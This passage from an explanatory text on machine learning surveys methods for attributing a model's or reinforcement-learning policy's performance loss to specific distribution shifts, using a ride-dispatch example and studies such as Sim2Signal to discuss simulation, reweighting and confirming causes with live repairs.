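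Budhathoki and colleagues warn that an unchanged mechanism will usually still get a nonzero contribution, because two samples from the same distribution produce slightly different fits. They recommend first testing each mechanism for change. If the test finds none, the analyst can fit the mechanism once to both samples combined and set its contribution to zero.

A change in the data may not affect a model's accuracy, so in *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide the change in performance among the changes in the data. They don't need a simulator, because they apply importance weighting to old cases.

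In the main example, a model trained on intensive-care patients in the American Midwest predicted deaths at hospitals in the South. The researchers had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew age was one of the shifts. The model's error, measured as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 per cent, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining then reduced the loss in performance by 36.6 per cent. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, with or without the original data. The result supports the finding that age contributed to the error, but nobody knew the true contributions of the other shifts.

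Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of changed inputs from that of changed outcomes. A model's error can rise because difficult cases have become more common, because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, or because the new data include inputs that were rare or absent in training. To measure the effect of changed outcomes, they compare the old and new data only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. In three tests, they used census data to predict whether people had jobs, and chose a fix to suit each diagnosis.

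| Problem with the training data | Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education was missing, and its distribution differed between states | Add education | 61% | 70% |
| Nobody was over 25 | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
| People aged 25 or under were overrepresented | Reweight the existing data | 69% | 80% |

The last two problems look alike, but reweighting can't help if the training data contain no older people. The researchers had created these problems themselves, so the right repairs were easier to find than they would be in practice.

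Cai and colleagues also examined DANN, a method that trains an image classifier to represent old and new images in similar ways. On satellite images, it reduced the error due to changed inputs, as intended, but the relationship between its representation and the correct answers became less stable. Overall, it did no better than ordinary training. A dispatch company that repaired one component and checked only that component could miss a similar loss elsewhere.

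### When actions change later states

Each dispatch decision moves a car and so affects what the policy faces next, whereas a prediction about one patient doesn't affect which patient arrives next. After the bridge closes, both policies soon face arrangements of cars that may never appear in the old logs, so reweighting those logs can't show what the policies would do. Even where the old logs include similar arrangements, the weights for whole evenings vary too much to be useful, as in off-policy evaluation. The company therefore needs a simulator in which both policies can act.

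In a predictive model, the distribution of inputs can be a cause in its own right, but among the five components that Wibowo and colleagues define, this is true only of the initial states. If the company applied Cai and colleagues' method to every logged assignment, it could blame "changed inputs" for a loss that began with the bridge.

Small errors can grow in this setting too. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a closed loop, where a system's actions affect what it observes next, amplifies any mismatch between simulation and reality. A replacement that looks accurate over one step should therefore also be checked over whole episodes.

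Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and more recent research covers parts of the problem. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) splits the transition dynamics into factors, one for each state variable. To value a policy after a known shift, it replaces the affected factors and recalculates the expected return. In the dispatch city, the company could use this to separate the effect of slower traffic from that of a new pattern of requests, even though both are part of the dynamics.

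In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran controlled replacements with policies that operate traffic lights. They trained each policy in one simulated environment and used a second as a stand-in for the real world. They adjusted the second environment until the policies produced nearly the same travel times in both, then changed observations, actions, transitions and rewards separately, in 33 settings across ten road networks.

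Every type of change made the policies perform worse. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds before the lights responded to a command reduced performance the most, but the losses varied so much between settings and networks that the type of change alone didn't predict them. The largest losses tended to occur on congested networks. A company therefore can't look up how much reward late observations usually lose and has to measure the loss for its own policy and city. Al Rafi and colleagues leave simultaneous changes to future work.

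*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) replaces parts of the environment in stages. An agent trained in simulation was tested first in the simulator, then with real-world inputs, then in a complete real system. Its normalized score was below 0.03 in both later tests, which the paper describes as near-complete failure. Real inputs alone were apparently enough to cause this failure. But because the score was already near zero before the final test, testing in this order can't show how much the rest of the real system would have lowered it alone.

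*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values for a different purpose, to show how much each feature of a state contributes to a policy's action or expected return. In a dice game, for example, learning that one die shows a six raises the expected return from 0.66 to 0.90. Such values could show that a dispatch policy relies heavily on car positions, but not how much reward it lost when the positions began to arrive late.

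None of this work estimates how much each of several simultaneous changes reduces a learned policy's lead over a simple rule, so the procedure in the dispatch example still needs testing.

### Confirming the cause with a repair

The simulations suggest a cause, which the company can test by making a repair in live service. It should first write down the result it expects, without using the Shapley values to calculate it. Fixing only the late positions should raise the gap from its present −10 to 5, a gain of 15 points. Adapting fully to the closed bridge instead should raise it from −10 to about 12, a gain of 22. These gains add up to 37, more than the total loss, because both include the extra 7 points that either repair alone would remove.

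Leest and colleagues define the gain from a repair in the same way, by restoring one mechanism and leaving the others as they are. In week 9 of their example, correcting an error in currency units would have helped the model far more than any other repair, but a test on the earlier mix of customers wrongly predicted that the correction would do slight harm. Undoing a change doesn't always help. In week 12, for example, replacing out-of-date listening records with current ones would have lowered the model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cancellations and false alarms.

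To test the phone repair, the company could switch between the old and new phone software in random blocks of time and run both dispatch policies under each. Detecting a 15-point rise in the gap between the policies would take about 223 evenings of each policy with the repair and as many without it, for a total of 892 evenings, or almost two and a half years in one city. The learned policy's return should rise from 55 to 75, which would take only about 126 evenings to detect. This shorter test would show that the repair helps the learned policy, but not how much of its lead over the simple rule the policy regains.

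The company can't reopen the bridge, so it has to retrain the policy in a simulator where the bridge is closed. The retrained policy may never beat the rule by 20 points again if planning helps less in the changed city. Its lead over the rule on new evenings in the updated simulator is a better target. If that lead is 9 points, a live lead of about 9 points would fit the diagnosis.

Extra training might have improved the policy anyway. To test this, the company can train a second copy for the same time in the old simulator. If both copies recover equally well in live service, the closed bridge probably didn't cause the lost reward.

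The company may have found the right cause even if the retrained policy doesn't recover. Al Rafi and colleagues knew that delayed commands had caused the losses in one group of their tests, yet a policy retrained with the delay recovered little. Two other methods removed most of the loss by predicting what the traffic would look like when each command took effect. With failed sensors, even the best method they tried often left the policy performing worse than before. Pensieve improved after retraining on Puffer's recordings but still trailed BBA. The remaining gap could have come from another cause or from a repair that only partly worked.
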